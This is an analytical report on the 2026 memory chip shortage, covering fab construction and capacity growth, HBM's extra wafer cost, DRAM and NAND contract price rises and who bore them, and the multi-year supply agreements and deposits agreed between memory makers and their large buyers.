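Samsung is equipping one fab, P4, and building another, P5, at its Pyeongtaek campus south of Seoul. P4's shell was standing before the shortage, and Samsung has been installing equipment section by section, partly for its newest DRAM. It stopped work on P5 in early 2024, while it was still recovering from the slump, and restarted in November 2025 with production planned for 2028. Without that pause of almost two years, P5 might have been producing memory in 2026, when prices were at record highs.

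Micron can add capacity faster by buying an existing fab than by building one. In January 2026 it agreed to buy a fab with a finished cleanroom in Tongluo, Taiwan, from the chipmaker Powerchip, and it expects significant shipments from there about 18 months later. Its first Idaho fab will have taken more than three and a half years from the start of construction to its first wafers. But buying a fab only moves the cleanroom from one chipmaker to another, and few companies have a fab to sell.

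The makers' forecasts of when the shortage will end differ. In October Samsung, citing market research firms, expected tight supply through 2028. According to 권, Samsung's reason was that even if the industry invests more in 2027, companies still need time to build the fabs and install the machines. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030. Micron told analysts it could not see when supply and demand would balance, even counting the industry's planned cleanrooms. The construction dates strongly support a shortage of new capacity through 2027. They support the 2030 forecast much less, because most of the fabs in the table will be running by then and whether the shortage continues will depend on demand.

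### Denser chips, spare floor space and new buildings

Memory makers measure supply by bit growth, the yearly increase in the number of bits of memory shipped. Micron expects the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by around 25% in 2026. SK Hynix expects about the same growth in 2027 because makers cannot supply more. So the growth rate is hardly changing, although all three large makers raised their investment by about half or more in 2026.

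The quickest way to produce more memory is to convert an existing line to a finer process, which shrinks the memory cells so more fit on each wafer. Micron's current DRAM process, 1-gamma, yields over 30% more bits per wafer than the one before. A conversion doesn't need a new site, and a company working line by line can usually finish one within about a year. Each line loses output while technicians swap its machines.

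A finer process also needs more steps, and therefore more machines and more floor space for each wafer. If 1-gamma needed 10% more floor space per wafer, a full cleanroom would gain only 18% in bits:

1.30 ÷ 1.10 = 1.18

The 10% figure is an assumption, but Micron is already planning for the effect. Its expansion in Japan, due at the end of 2028, is meant to make room for conversions to newer processes. SK Hynix told analysts that each finer process was adding fewer bits than the one before. Micron's next DRAM and NAND processes will not start volume production until the second half of 2027.

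NAND makers convert production lines to make chips with more layers of memory cells. The toolmaker Lam Research told analysts in July that its customers were adding NAND supply in the near term mainly by converting installed machines to make chips with 200 layers or more, according to StatementDog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026). SK Hynix plans to have more than half of its South Korean NAND capacity on its 321-layer process by the end of 2026. The added supply has been slow to reach customers. SK Hynix's NAND shipments fell slightly in the third quarter, partly because it concentrated on more valuable drives, and it forecast growth of only about 5% in the fourth.

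Equipping an empty cleanroom adds more. SK Hynix shipped about 10% more DRAM in the third quarter than in the second, measured in bits, and it forecast a further rise of around 25% in the fourth. Together those make:

1.10 × 1.25 = 1.375

That is an increase of more than a third in half a year. The company attributed the fourth-quarter rise to M15X and to a faster conversion to 1c, which The Korea Times (2026) described as the sixth generation of 10-nanometer-class DRAM. The forecast is the best evidence that a memory maker can respond quickly when it has a cleanroom ready. SK Hynix can't repeat the increase soon because M15X will be full by the end of the year and the next large space, at Yongin, opens in 2027.

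New fabs add the most capacity, but slowly. SK Hynix plans to double its memory capacity over five years, according to *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토* (권, 2026). That is growth of about 15% a year. If the company is counting wafers, it would still need about 9% more bits per wafer each year to keep up with DRAM growth of 25%. New fabs alone would not be enough at the announced pace, and the conversions would have to continue in both new and old fabs.

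### Why a bit of HBM takes more silicon

The shift to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) works against these gains because a wafer of HBM chips holds far fewer usable bits than a wafer of ordinary DRAM made with the same process.

Part of the reason is that the vertical connections in an HBM stack and their circuits take up space on every chip that could otherwise hold memory cells. Manufacturing losses are also higher. A maker has to thin the chips, stack them and join them without breaking any connection, and one bad layer can spoil a stack of otherwise good chips.

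In March 2024 the research firm TrendForce estimated that an HBM chip was 35–45% larger than an ordinary DDR5 chip of the same capacity and process. It put the yield, the share of products that work, at 20–30% lower. With the midpoints of those ranges, the wafer area per usable bit compared with DDR5 is:

1.40 ÷ 0.75 = 1.87

Micron gave a higher ratio the same month, telling investors that HBM3E needed about three times as many wafers as DDR5 for the same number of bits. HBM3E was a newer and more demanding generation than most of the HBM then on the market, which may explain part of the gap. A fair range is two to three times as many wafers as DDR5.

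Suppose a company makes 100 wafers a month, 20 of them for HBM, and call the bits on one ordinary wafer one unit. At Micron's ratio, its output is:

80 + 20 ÷ 3 = 86.7 units

If it moves another 10 wafers to HBM, the output becomes:

70 + 30 ÷ 3 = 80 units

Total memory falls by about 8%, even though the fab has as many machines as before and is just as busy. Ordinary memory falls by more than the total, from 80 units to 70. The company would need about eight more wafers a month for every 100 it had to get back to 86.7 units at the new mix. At the lower ratio of 1.87, total memory falls by about 5%.

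Later generations will probably make the ratio worse. Samsung told analysts in October that the next two, HBM4E and HBM5, have larger chips and need more metal wiring steps, and it listed both among its reasons for expecting tight supply in 2028. SK Hynix's claim that more investment and more fabs do not mean more supply is too strong, since its own DRAM shipments were rising steeply as M15X filled up. But estimates of future memory output based on the number or cost of new fabs will be too high.

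### Shorter stacks

Customers have a way to spread scarce HBM over more accelerators: they can use fewer layers in each stack. In August Nvidia reportedly asked Samsung and SK Hynix for a larger share of eight-layer HBM4 for its Vera Rubin accelerators. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*, gave heat, packaging yields and scarce memory as the reasons. A Vera Rubin accelerator has 288 gigabytes of HBM4 in eight stacks. Each stack has 12 layers, and each layer holds three gigabytes:

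8 × 12 × 3 = 288 gigabytes

With eight layers, the same accelerator would have:

8 × 8 × 3 = 192 gigabytes

A supply of 9,600 working memory chips is enough for 100 accelerators with 12-layer stacks or 150 with eight-layer stacks. The total amount of memory is the same, but Nvidia can sell 50% more accelerators with eight-layer stacks if it can get the processors and packaging.

An accelerator with shorter memory stacks keeps most of its speed. The number of data connections depends on the number of stacks, not their height, so eight short stacks can in principle deliver data as fast as eight tall ones. Shorter stacks are also easier to make. If 99% of layers joined correctly, about 92% of eight-layer stacks would work, compared with 89% of 12-layer ones. This calculation simplifies real yields, but 권 (2026) also reported in *HBM 공급난에 엔비디아·AMD 사양 조정…삼성·SK 몸값 더 오르나* that taller stacks are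 harder to produce and good yields are harder to secure.

Shorter memory stacks raise costs for users with large models. A trillion-parameter model that fits on four accelerators with 288 gigabytes each needs six with 192, so the operator has to buy two more processors and saves no memory. Jobs that don't fill the available memory are little affected. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said on the company's second-quarter call that all customers were looking at how to optimize their memory, and that AMD could adjust the amount where extra memory did little to lower the total cost of a task.

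Nvidia is considering larger cuts for Rubin Ultra, an accelerator due in the second half of 2027. It had planned up to one terabyte (about 1,000 gigabytes) of HBM4E per processor, but the technology site The Information reported in August that some test samples had only 192 or 256 gigabytes. Going from 12 layers to eight removes only a third of the memory, so those samples must also have had fewer stacks than the original design. Eight stacks of eight layers would give 192 gigabytes with three-gigabyte chips and 256 gigabytes with four-gigabyte chips. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported that Nvidia was moving toward eight layers, though it had not settled the final specification as of August.

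SK Hynix confirmed the general practice in October without naming a customer. It said that making lower stacks was a way to get more stacks from the same total capacity, and that its long-term forecast for HBM demand had not changed. Denser chips would make up for much of the capacity lost by using fewer layers. A 12-layer HBM4 stack holds 36 gigabytes, and an eight-layer stack of four-gigabyte HBM4E chips would hold 32, or 11% less.

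Each stack also needs its own base die, a logic chip that connects it to the processor, so putting the same number of memory chips in eight-layer stacks requires 50% more base dies and more assembly and testing. SK Hynix said it had included this in its production plans. Even this change would take at least seven months from the reported request. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* that the two suppliers aim to start volume shipments in the second quarter of 2027.

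### Orders at the toolmakers

Memory makers' budgets turn into orders for machines, and toolmakers' forecasts show how quickly those orders grew in 2026. Lam estimated that all chipmakers together spent $110 billion in 2025 on wafer fabrication equipment, the machines inside fabs, according to Longport. In January it forecast $135 billion for 2026 and said that a shortage of cleanroom space was holding back spending and pushing much of it into the second half of the year, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Lam had raised the forecast to $140 billion by April, according to MarketBeat (2026), and to slightly over $150 billion by July. In October, EconoTimes' *Lam Projects Wafer-Fabrication Equipment Spending Above $200 Billion in 2027* (2026) reported that Lam expects more than $200 billion in 2027.

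These totals include machines for foundries as well as memory makers. Memory accounted for 46% of Lam's equipment sales from April to June, up from 39% in the previous quarter.

Applied Materials saw the same rise, with DRAM revenue from May to July 52% higher than a year earlier, according to its *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Customers announced more than ten new fab projects in that quarter. The largest customers now give the company rolling forecasts of their needs over the next eight quarters. Applied Materials is hiring and training staff so that it can double its quarterly output of machines by 2028.

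ASML has the longest queue. In July ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 standard EUV machines and about 130 immersion machines, an older type that prints coarser patterns through a thin film of water. It planned to make 30% more of each in 2027 and was studying another 30% increase for 2028. Those increases would bring EUV capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

Three months later, in October, ASML said that its planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand and that it was looking for ways to go beyond the second 30%, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and even 2030.

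SK Hynix has earmarked 11.9 trillion won ($8 billion) for EUV machines, enough to buy about 30 at roughly $250 million each. That is nearly half of ASML's capacity for 2026. Samsung, Micron, TSMC and Intel want the same machines. Tokyo Electron also has to keep up with demand, because it makes nearly all the equipment that coats wafers with light-sensitive film before EUV printing and develops the film afterward.

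Demand forecasts can be inflated during a shortage, because a chipmaker that fears a long wait has a reason to ask for more machines than it needs and cut the order later. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, notes that interest in a future order is not a sale and that customers' forecasts can change before delivery. Down payments are firmer evidence of demand. Lam's deferred revenue, mostly money it has received for work still to be done, rose by $213 million to $2.43 billion between March and June, and down payments were the largest cause. The increase reflects a real commitment from customers, but it is small compared with Lam's quarterly sales of $6.7 billion.

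### Cleanrooms or machines

Cleanroom space was the tighter limit through at least the middle of 2026. Lam's sales by product fit this well. Between the first and second quarters, its sales of NAND equipment more than doubled to about $1 billion, while its sales of DRAM equipment stayed at about $1 billion. NAND makers were converting lines in fabs they already had, but DRAM makers wanted to add wafers as well, which required floor space that was not yet ready. In August, Applied Materials forecast a very large increase in its DRAM revenue for the second half of the year, as customers began to open more cleanrooms.

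The limit was somewhat flexible. Lam's forecast for 2026 rose by more than $15 billion between January and July, far too quickly for anyone to have built new fabs in response. Conversions explain part of the increase. Applied Materials also said its customers had found new ways to deal with the lack of space, and the company now sells a machine for growing crystal layers on DRAM wafers that uses 20% less cleanroom space than its predecessors.

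Upgrades to installed machines also help, since they let a fab process more wafers an hour without more floor space. ASML earned €3.3 billion from service and upgrades in the third quarter, more than a quarter of its sales. As Nordqvist noted, the rest of the fab has to keep pace, so a faster printing machine doesn't increase output if wafers then wait for etching.

From 2027, machines, at least those for EUV, are likely to limit new capacity more than cleanroom space does. The cleanrooms at Yongin, Idaho and Tongluo will be ready for machines in the same two years that ASML expects to fall short of demand. In its October outlook, Lam named both cleanrooms and shortages of some components as possible limits in 2027. A memory maker without a new cleanroom can convert old lines for a while, but its most advanced DRAM needs EUV machines, which only ASML makes. Companies that ordered early will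 be able to fill their new fabs, but others could wait months for machines after finishing a cleanroom.

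## How the shortage raised memory prices, and who paid

Memory makers could add little output before 2027, so the extra demand of 2026 mostly raised prices. By the last quarter of the year, large buyers were paying roughly six times as much for ordinary DRAM as in the summer of 2025. Hyperscalers paid much of the increase out of their capex budgets. Phone and PC makers also paid more, and passed part of the cost on to customers.

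### How buyers and makers agree on a price

Memory makers sell most of their output under contract. A large buyer, such as a hyperscaler, a PC maker or a phone brand, typically agrees on rough volumes for the year and negotiates the price every quarter. Talks can run well into the quarter they cover. According to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026), suppliers did not expect to settle phone memory prices for April to June until late May. Samsung seemed to be raising its prices in one sharp step, and SK Hynix more gradually.

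The spot market is much smaller. Distributors and module makers (firms that buy chips and assemble them into memory sticks) trade there daily, and companies with urgent orders can buy memory at the going price. Spot prices usually move first, and negotiators can cite them in the next round of contract talks, but contract prices affect spot prices too. In May, Electronics Media's *Memory Spot Price Update* reported that unexpectedly high contract settlements had supported NAND spot prices. That week buyers were raising their bids for DDR5, the current standard for PC and server memory, while trade in the older DDR4 was sluggish.

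In a shortage, memory makers also decide which customers get memory. They can use much of the same factory space for server modules, phone memory or HBM, and in 2026 they put servers first. According to TrendForce, suppliers had extremely low stocks in the second quarter and prioritized large modules for AI servers, which left less for PC and phone makers. Cloud companies accepted price increases more readily than other customers, who then accepted them too to secure their own supplies.

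This gave sellers unusual power. In January Tobey Gonnerman, president of the chip distributor Fusion Worldwide, told Reuters that sellers were taking a "pay-it-or-leave-it" approach, according to a report carried by The Standard. In April Park Joon-deok, who leads DRAM marketing at SK Hynix, said customers were putting volume before price, according to The Investor's *Chipmaker smashes Q1 records, upbeat on memory upcycle outlook*. This makes sense for a hyperscaler because servers can't run without memory, so refusing a high quote may leave far more expensive processors idle.

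HBM prices react more slowly than ordinary DRAM prices because makers agree on HBM prices and volumes with customers in advance, whereas increases in ordinary DRAM prices quickly reach makers' results (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 2분기 영업이익 60.5조원 사상 최대…컨센은 하회*). SK Hynix's second-quarter revenue was 3.9% below analysts' forecasts, and some observers blamed its concentration on HBM.

SK Hynix has since settled its 2027 HBM prices and volumes with its main customers. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, the HBM in an accelerator with 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) would cost about $6,900 to $12,700.

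### Contract prices since late 2025

The table shows how much contract prices rose from one quarter to the next. Conventional DRAM means all DRAM except HBM.

| Quarter | Conventional DRAM | NAND |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 45–50% | – |
| January–March 2026 | 93–98% | 55–60% |
| April–June 2026 | 58–63% | 70–75% |
| July–September 2026 | 13–18% | 10–15% |
| October–December 2026 | 10–15% | 15–20% |

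All the figures are TrendForce's. The DRAM figure for January to March is a result, and the rest are forecasts from shortly before or during the quarter. Multiplying the midpoints for DRAM gives:

1.475 × 1.955 × 1.605 × 1.155 × 1.125 = 6.0

Memory that cost $100 in the third quarter of 2025 would therefore cost about $600 at the end of 2026, or between $550 and about $660 using the low and high ends of the ranges. NAND prices rose about 3.6 times over the four quarters of 2026.

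DRAM prices were climbing steeply before the hyperscalers published their budgets. SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025) reported a forecast that prices would rise 45–50% in late 2025. On February 2, two days before Alphabet gave its guidance, TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) raised its forecast for the first-quarter increase from 55–60% to 90–95%. Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026) shows that the actual increase was slightly higher than the revised forecast.

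At the end of March, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast another very large rise in memory prices. The increases then became much smaller. In July, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) reported that PC and phone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford. By the fourth quarter, long-term agreements also capped prices for about half of all DRAM purchases, according to 박's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026).

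Other reports gave higher figures. *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (Li, 2026) reported that suppliers had signaled increases of around 30% for the third quarter, and more for server memory. In October, *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (东方财富网, 2026) put the DRAM increases at about 80% in the second quarter, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth.

Price increases of 80% and 40% look too high for the DRAM market as a whole, though some customers may well have paid them. DRAM revenue rose 59.5% in the second quarter, to $154.7 billion, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), and 24.5% in the third, to $192.6 billion. Unless makers shipped less memory than in the previous quarter, the average price can't have risen faster than revenue. HBM prices pull that average down somewhat, but probably not enough to explain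 the difference.

Third-quarter DRAM revenue growth also varied widely among makers, from 10.4% at Micron to 19.4% at Samsung and 43.4% at SK Hynix. 박 attributes SK Hynix's lead to steep price increases for North American cloud companies. Prices can also depend heavily on when a maker negotiates its contracts. In the last quarter of 2025, Micron's average price rose only about 17%, the smallest increase among the three large makers, because it had negotiated earlier than its Korean rivals, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*.

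TrendForce expects prices to rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second, and at most 5% in each of the last two. At the midpoints of these ranges, prices at the end of 2027 would still be 19% higher than a year earlier. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects smaller increases through the first quarter and stable prices from around the middle of the year.

### How much of the revenue growth was price

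Revenue is bits sold multiplied by the average price per bit, so dividing revenue growth by bit growth shows how much the average price rose. Nam reported that SK Hynix's third-quarter revenue was 328% higher than a year earlier, or 4.28 times as large.

SK Hynix gives its bit growth quarter by quarter, so a yearly figure has to combine four of them. Its DRAM shipments rose by a low single-digit percentage in the last quarter of 2025, stayed flat in the first quarter of 2026 and rose about 10% in the third. For the second quarter it forecast a high single-digit rise, according to Quartr's *SK hynix (000660) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Taking 3% and 8% for the two vaguer figures gives:

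1.03 × 1.00 × 1.08 × 1.10 = 1.22

The price must then have risen to:

4.28 ÷ 1.22 = 3.5 times its level a year earlier

Without the price increases, selling 22% more memory would have added only about 5.4 trillion won ($4 billion) to quarterly revenue. The actual increase was about 80 trillion won ($60 billion), so more than 90% of it depended on higher prices.

The estimate is rough because it applies DRAM volumes to all of SK Hynix's revenue, including NAND. NAND shipments fell 10% in the first quarter, were forecast to rise around 15% in the second, and fell slightly in the third, so they probably changed little over the period. Including them would lower the volume growth and raise the price estimate.

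A shift in the company's sales toward expensive products also raises the average price, even if no customer pays more for the same chip. HBM4 costs more than HBM3E, and shipments of DDR5 for servers rose more than 40% in the third quarter, as 董 reported. But HBM also held the average down, because its prices followed the market slowly. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose more than fivefold over the same year, according to TrendForce.

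Exchange rates also complicate the calculation, because makers generally price memory in dollars but SK Hynix reports in won. If the won were 5% stronger than a year earlier, dollar prices would have risen about 5% more than the calculation suggests.

For the third quarter alone, the company gave growth rates for both volume and price. It shipped about 10% more DRAM than in the second quarter at an average price in the high 20s of percent higher. With 28% for the price:

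1.10 × 1.28 = 1.41

An increase of 41% is close to the 43.4% that TrendForce calculated for SK Hynix's DRAM revenue in dollars.

Higher prices also account for most of the growth in DRAM revenue across the industry. Counterpoint found that revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter while shipments rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. That implies an average price 4.5 times as high. The 4% is hard to reconcile with Micron's forecast of about 25% more DRAM in 2026, but even if shipments had risen 25%, the average price would have been 3.75 times as high.

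### What the hyperscalers' extra money bought

Microsoft's April forecast of roughly $190 billion for 2026 included about $25 billion for higher component prices. That is 13% of the total, but a much larger share of the growth. The forecast was 61% above the previous year's spending, which must have been about $118 billion. Higher component prices therefore made up about 35% of the planned increase:

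25 ÷ (190 − 118) = 0.35

Without the price increases, Microsoft's spending would have grown 40%. The $25 billion added by higher prices equals about 70% of the amount by which the forecast exceeded analysts' expectations, so inflation may account for most of the unexpected spending.

If higher component prices made up the same 13% of the other three companies' budgets, they would account for nearly $100 billion of the four companies' 2026 capex. That is about as much as the companies added to their guidance between January and July, before Microsoft's accounting change. The comparison is only suggestive, because the January budgets must already have allowed for some price increases, and Amazon spends a lot on warehouses and satellites, which need little memory.

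Suppose a company plans to spend $10 billion on servers, including $2 billion for memory. If memory prices triple, the same servers cost $14 billion. Raising the budget by 50%, to $15 billion, would then buy only 7% more servers than originally planned.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and NAND will account for 47% of major cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Those shares are hard to believe, because Microsoft and Alphabet spend about two thirds of their capex on equipment of all kinds. If memory took 47% of the total, less than a third of the equipment money would be left for processors and everything else in the servers and networks, and at 68% nothing would be left. Memory's share is surely rising, because its price has risen much faster than the budgets, but it could reach TrendForce's 2027 figure only if the companies' mix of spending were very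 different.

The four hyperscalers' extra spending did buy them more memory, partly at the expense of other buyers. Their combined capital expenditure rose 84% in the year to the third quarter, while the world's supply of DRAM was growing by 25% at most. They could equip many more servers only by taking a larger share of that supply. They were also bidding against each other, which raised the price for all of them.

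### Phones, PCs and their buyers

Samsung both gained and lost from the shortage. Its chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won ($80 billion) in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). Its mobile and network business lost 0.6 trillion won ($0.5 billion) on revenue of 37.7 trillion ($28 billion), after losing 0.7 trillion in the second quarter. Samsung said memory costs had hurt the business's profits, according to 박's report of the October 29 call.

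In the last quarter of 2025, Samsung's mobile business still made a profit of 1.9 trillion won ($1.3 billion), and its chip division made 16.4 trillion ($11.5 billion). Over the next three quarters, the mobile result worsened by 2.5 trillion won while the chip division's profit grew by about 90 trillion. Samsung's shareholders therefore gained far more from chips than they lost on phones, but phone brands that don't make memory had no such gain.

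Phone memory prices rose quickly. The average price of LPDDR4X, an older type common in cheaper phones, rose by at least 70–75% in the second quarter. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* projected a further rise of 8–13% for phone memory as a whole in the third quarter. If LPDDR4X followed the wider market, its price nearly doubled in two quarters. Phone brands had accepted suppliers' quotes almost unconditionally in the first half of the year, but by the third quarter they were bargaining hard.

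An increase like that hurts makers of cheap phones most. Suppose a $150 phone contains $25 of memory and a $1,000 phone contains $75. If memory prices rise 90%, the cheap phone costs $22.50 more to make, which is 15% of its selling price, while the expensive phone costs $67.50 more, or about 7%. A brand can reduce the memory in a cheap phone, but it has less to remove than in an expensive one.

Samsung expects the low end of the phone market to keep shrinking in 2027, with the industry selling fewer phones but earning more revenue. It plans to concentrate on its most expensive models and steer buyers of basic phones toward better ones, so customers who want a cheap phone will have fewer models to choose from. New foldable phones and watches already raised its average selling price in the third quarter and helped narrow its mobile loss.

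In China, phone shipments fell 4.3% in the second quarter from a year earlier. Makers of Android phones there raised the prices of new models or launched fewer basic ones, according to 박's July report on SK Hynix. The memory shortage probably contributed to the decline but can't explain all of it, because shipments had already fallen in each of the four previous quarters and phone memory became scarce only in late 2025.

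Lower phone sales hardly reduced DRAM prices, because makers moved capacity from phones to servers as demand from phone brands weakened. The drop in sales had more effect on storage prices. In the third quarter, the NAND storage chips used in phones became relatively plentiful, and suppliers had to settle for smaller price increases.

Older kinds of DRAM became scarce for a different reason. The large makers were deliberately cutting production of the types used in televisions and set-top boxes, and Taiwanese companies could only partly make up for the lost supply. DRAM revenue at Nanya, a Taiwanese company that mostly makes chips its larger rivals are giving up, rose more than fourfold, from $970 million in the last quarter of 2025 to $4.18 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

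PC makers were in a slightly better position on volume because they had agreed on quantities for 2026 in advance, and memory makers kept delivering those quantities even as they moved capacity to servers. PC makers still had to pay the new prices, and in July TrendForce expected retail laptop prices to rise across the board. Apple raised the prices of Macs, iPads and some other products by $100–300, but did not raise iPhone prices. Tim Cook, then its chief executive, had said in June that memory costs made higher prices unavoidable.

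*記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that higher memory prices were adding to the cost of finished laptops in the fourth quarter and holding back sales. PC makers kept buying memory anyway because they expected DRAM to remain scarce in 2027. To save money, some were also reconsidering GDDR6, an older type of graphics memory, even though suppliers were withdrawing from it.

The outlook for these buyers may be worse than the smaller price increases suggest. In late October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. That range probably describes the supply left for customers outside the data center business. It can't describe total output, since TrendForce expects DRAM shipments to rise in the fourth quarter and SK Hynix alone forecast an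 increase of about 25%. A PC maker whose 2026 supply agreement is running out could then have to build fewer computers, whatever price it is willing to pay.

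## Multi-year supply contracts and customer deposits

During 2026 the largest memory buyers signed long-term agreements (LTAs), which fix their supply for several years, and many agreed to pay large deposits. Micron (2026) announced its first five-year contract in March. By the end of October Micron had 26 agreements, and Samsung and SK Hynix had 24 contract customers between them, although some hyperscalers probably have contracts with more than one of the three. A PC maker whose supply agreement ends in December 2026 will have to compete for memory with companies that already have contracts through 2030.

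Multi-year contracts give buyers the secure supply they most lack, and give makers firm orders and a minimum price. At Micron, though, the minimum is probably only about half the mid-2026 market price, so revenue could fall substantially even if every customer honored its contract.

### Agreements before 2026

Memory makers used the term long-term agreement (LTA) well before 2026, but for much weaker agreements. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told an investor conference in August that the name had been a misnomer, because the old agreements lasted 12 months and did not oblige the customer to buy anything. He described them as handshake deals (박, 2026, *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀*).

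Mehrotra was promoting the new contracts, but Micron's accounts support what he said. The fiscal 2025 note *Revenue and Customer Contract Liabilities* describes substantially all of the company's customer contracts as short-term, with fixed, negotiated prices and payment due soon after delivery.

Weak purchase commitments caused problems for both buyers and makers. In a shortage, a buyer could order more memory than it needed from several makers and cancel the surplus later without penalty. In a slump, it could take less than it had promised or demand a lower price. Makers had to decide whether to build fabs, which would take three years, with no reliable orders beyond the next 12 months.

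### The new terms, clause by clause

Micron has published the most detail about its contracts, which it calls strategic customer agreements. Most run for five years, from the start of 2026 to the end of 2030, but carmakers and their suppliers usually sign for three. Samsung and SK Hynix also normally sign for five years. *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity* (Han, 2026) reported in September that the large makers were lengthening their agreements from three years to five.

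The contract sets a separate volume for each year. Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, told analysts on a June call that customers wanted to sign for more than the company could offer (Micron, 2026). The agreements cover DRAM and NAND, plus HBM for hyperscalers that need it.

A take-or-pay clause requires the buyer to pay the agreed price for the agreed volume, whether or not it collects the memory. Sadana said the contracts have no provision for customers to cancel.

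In the largest agreements, the two sides still negotiate the price every quarter, but it must stay between a floor and a ceiling. For existing products, the ceiling is generally the market price in the second quarter of 2026. Micron has not disclosed the floor, but says that its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) at that price would be well above the peak of any earlier cycle. New products such as DDR6 or the next generation of HBM will cost extra because they are more expensive to make per bit.

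In September, Micron expected about three quarters of its contract revenue to come from agreements with a defined pricing framework, mostly a price floor and ceiling, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript. The rest will come from agreements whose prices follow the market. Micron also said it was negotiating any new pricing at higher levels, so the customers that signed first probably have the lowest ceilings.

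Micron expected $22 billion in customer commitments under the 16 agreements it had signed by June. About $18 billion of that was cash, and the other $4 billion was letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the customer doesn't. The cash is a deposit, separate from the price of the memory. Micron returns it on a fixed schedule, mostly in the second half of the contract, provided the customer has bought what it promised.

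S&P Global (2026) noted that the deposits are unrestricted, so Micron can use the money freely until it has to repay customers who meet their contract commitments. In Micron's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026), finance chief Mark Murphy said the company would receive about $10 billion in deposits in the quarter ending in early September. Micron records deposits as financing, so they add to its cash balance but not to its free cash flow.

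Fortune (2026) reported that customers who back out of the contracts do not get their money back. Sadana described stricter terms. If a customer fails to buy, Micron can deduct money from the deposit and pursue other remedies, and the customer remains liable for the rest of its purchases.

Samsung says it receives prepayments in installments over the life of the contract. By July 30 it had received about a quarter of the agreed total, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript, but it could not disclose the amount because of confidentiality terms. It also sets minimum prices for mainstream products. SK Hynix's contracts include an agreed price range and deposits, which the company says help turn customers' purchase plans into orders.

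Samsung's contracts have an unusual clause under which Samsung and the customer negotiate each year over adding another year, so a contract that they keep renewing always has about five years left. If a customer declines, Samsung still has around four years of orders and an early warning that the customer's plans have changed. Micron has extended two of its agreements by a year, to the end of 2031, and has signed others that run until then. SK Hynix is discussing longer terms with some customers.

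### Coverage at the three makers

The table shows the position each company reported in the autumn, with Samsung's contract terms taken from its July call.

| | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 14 customers | 10 customers, with 10 more in talks | 26 agreements |
| Usual term | five years | five years, with yearly talks on extension | five years, or three for automotive customers |
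| Coverage | over 50% of 2027 and 2028 capacity | target of 60–70% of 2030 capacity | over 35% of revenue through 2030 |
| Price | agreed range | minimum for mainstream products | mostly a floor and a ceiling |
| Money from customers | deposits | prepayments | $32 billion of commitments, mostly cash |
| Contracted future revenue | – | – | about $150 billion |

The coverage figures measure different things. SK Hynix's is a share of capacity in two particular years. Samsung's is a target, though the company said in October that it was increasingly likely to reach it (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중"*). Micron's is a share of revenue, which is lower than the share of volume when contracts cap prices below the market price.

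Han's supply-chain sources gave higher figures in September: about 70% of capacity at the two Korean makers, 60% at Micron and 50% at Kioxia, a Japanese NAND maker. For Samsung, 70% matches the top of the company's target. For SK Hynix, 70% is well above the "more than 50 percent" that Nam reported six weeks later, so the sources may have counted contracts still under negotiation. The companies' own figures are safer to use.

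In July, Samsung had signed multi-year contracts with five leading data center customers and was close to agreement with five more, according to *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026). By late October it had ten contracts. *삼성 “메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상”* (김, 2026) reported that demand for them had spread from hyperscalers, server makers and processor designers to phone, car and network equipment companies. Some existing customers wanted more memory for years already under contract, but Samsung said it had little to spare.

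Micron's early customers were also more varied than one would guess from its deposits. Its first 16 agreements were with four very large customers, three medium-sized ones and nine smaller automotive companies. The agreements covered about 20% of its DRAM volume and a third of its NAND volume through 2030. A car company buys little memory compared with a hyperscaler but can't finish a car without it, and Sadana said Micron tries to limit shortages in the auto industry.

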